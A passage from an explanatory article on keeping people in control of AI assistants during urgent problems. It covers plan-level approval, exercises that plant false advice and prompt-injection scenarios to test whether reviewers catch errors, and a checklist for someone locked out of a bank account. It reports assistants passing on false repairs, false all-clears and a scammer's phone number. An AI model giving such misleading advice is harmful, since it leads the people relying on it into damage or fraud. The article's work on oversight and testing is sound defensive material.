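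It may also help if the assistant asks for approval of its whole plan. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. The difference suggests that people read plans more closely, though some of those rejections are surely matters of taste. In an outage, the engineer would also see the diagnosis before approving any of the steps based on it.

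### Exercises with corrupted advice

Responders seldom learn which of their assistant's answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues note that this feedback may be rarest where over-reliance matters most. An exercise can give responders that feedback on the same day.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through an imaginary incident, and lists prompt injection among the scenarios. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output during normal work to see whether the reviewer catches them. It also suggests moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task to prevent fatigue and to keep them from accepting an agent's output without thinking after long use.

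An exercise for the online shop could include a false repair surrounded by correct details, a false all-clear and several pieces of sound advice. The organisers would record how often the engineer caught the false advice and how many minutes her checks took. These measurements would replace the invented values of d and t. As in Anthropic's test, the organisers could change only the text on the screen, so that approving a dangerous command would not run it.

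A few exercises can't measure a team's skill precisely. A team that catches all five planted errors might still miss almost half of such errors in the long run. None of these experiments tested whether practice helps in a real incident. The best reason to expect some benefit is that students in Jones and colleagues' study resisted a misleading assistant much better after they had learned which of its earlier answers were wrong.

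### Advice for a person alone with an urgent account problem

A person who is locked out of a bank account has no runbook or second approver. She can usually still find a contact that doesn't depend on the assistant, often within a minute:

1. **Ignore phone numbers and links in the assistant's answer**, even if it calls them official. Use the number printed on the bank card or a statement, or open the company's app.
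2. **If money may be leaving the account, freeze the card first.** Many banking apps allow this, and the owner can reverse it later. Then call the bank.
3. **Don't share a password or one-time code, install an app or run a command** because a caller or an assistant says it will fix the problem. Hang up and call back on the printed number.
4. **Don't use a second assistant to confirm the first.** Google and ChatGPT both gave the number of the impostor who deceived Alex Rivlin. A bank branch or a relative with an old statement is a better check.
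5. **If a payment or password has already gone to a scammer, tell the bank at once** and change the password from a device the scammer has not touched.

An assistant can still explain an unfamiliar term or help her write down what happened before she calls.
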